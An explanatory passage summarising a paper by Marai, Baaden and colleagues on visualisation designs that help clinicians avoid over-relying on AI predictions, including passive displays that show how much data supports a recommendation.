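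In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) argue that visualisation researchers now need to support scepticism as well as trust. They write that earlier work partly assumed people would be reluctant to use AI, whereas many now rely on it too much. For example, they describe clinicians who unconditionally trusted a model's predictions about patients, although the team knew some of the predictions were wrong. This one team's experience doesn't show how common over-reliance is, but it fits the experiments with physicians.

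Marai and colleagues also identify a weakness of visual analytics for this purpose. Interactive tools help people who want to explore a model, such as its developers, but someone who already trusts a model completely has little reason to explore it. The researchers compare this to spam filters, which most people, including themselves, never investigate as long as the filters work reasonably well. One of their medical tools has a gallery of patients similar to the current one. The experts who helped build the tool liked the gallery, but a wider group of users neither used it nor saw its value.

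Marai and colleagues therefore suggest displays that show a model's limits without requiring any interaction. In one design for cancer treatment, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supports a recommendation. The clinician also sees a second prediction beside the model's, based on the most similar patients and meant to make her pause and think. The designers had considered plain text warnings, which Marai and colleagues compare to ineffective legal disclaimers, and more conspicuous markers, which hid the prediction.

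A display like this is for a clinician who has a few minutes per patient and needs to know whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong, whereas most tools for developers are for someone who needs enough detail to find a fault and may spend an hour looking for it. Marai and colleagues present their agenda as a set of open questions. To test such a display, researchers would have to count both the wrong recommendations that clinicians accept and the correct ones they reject, because a warning that makes clinicians doubt every recommendation wouldn't calibrate their trust.
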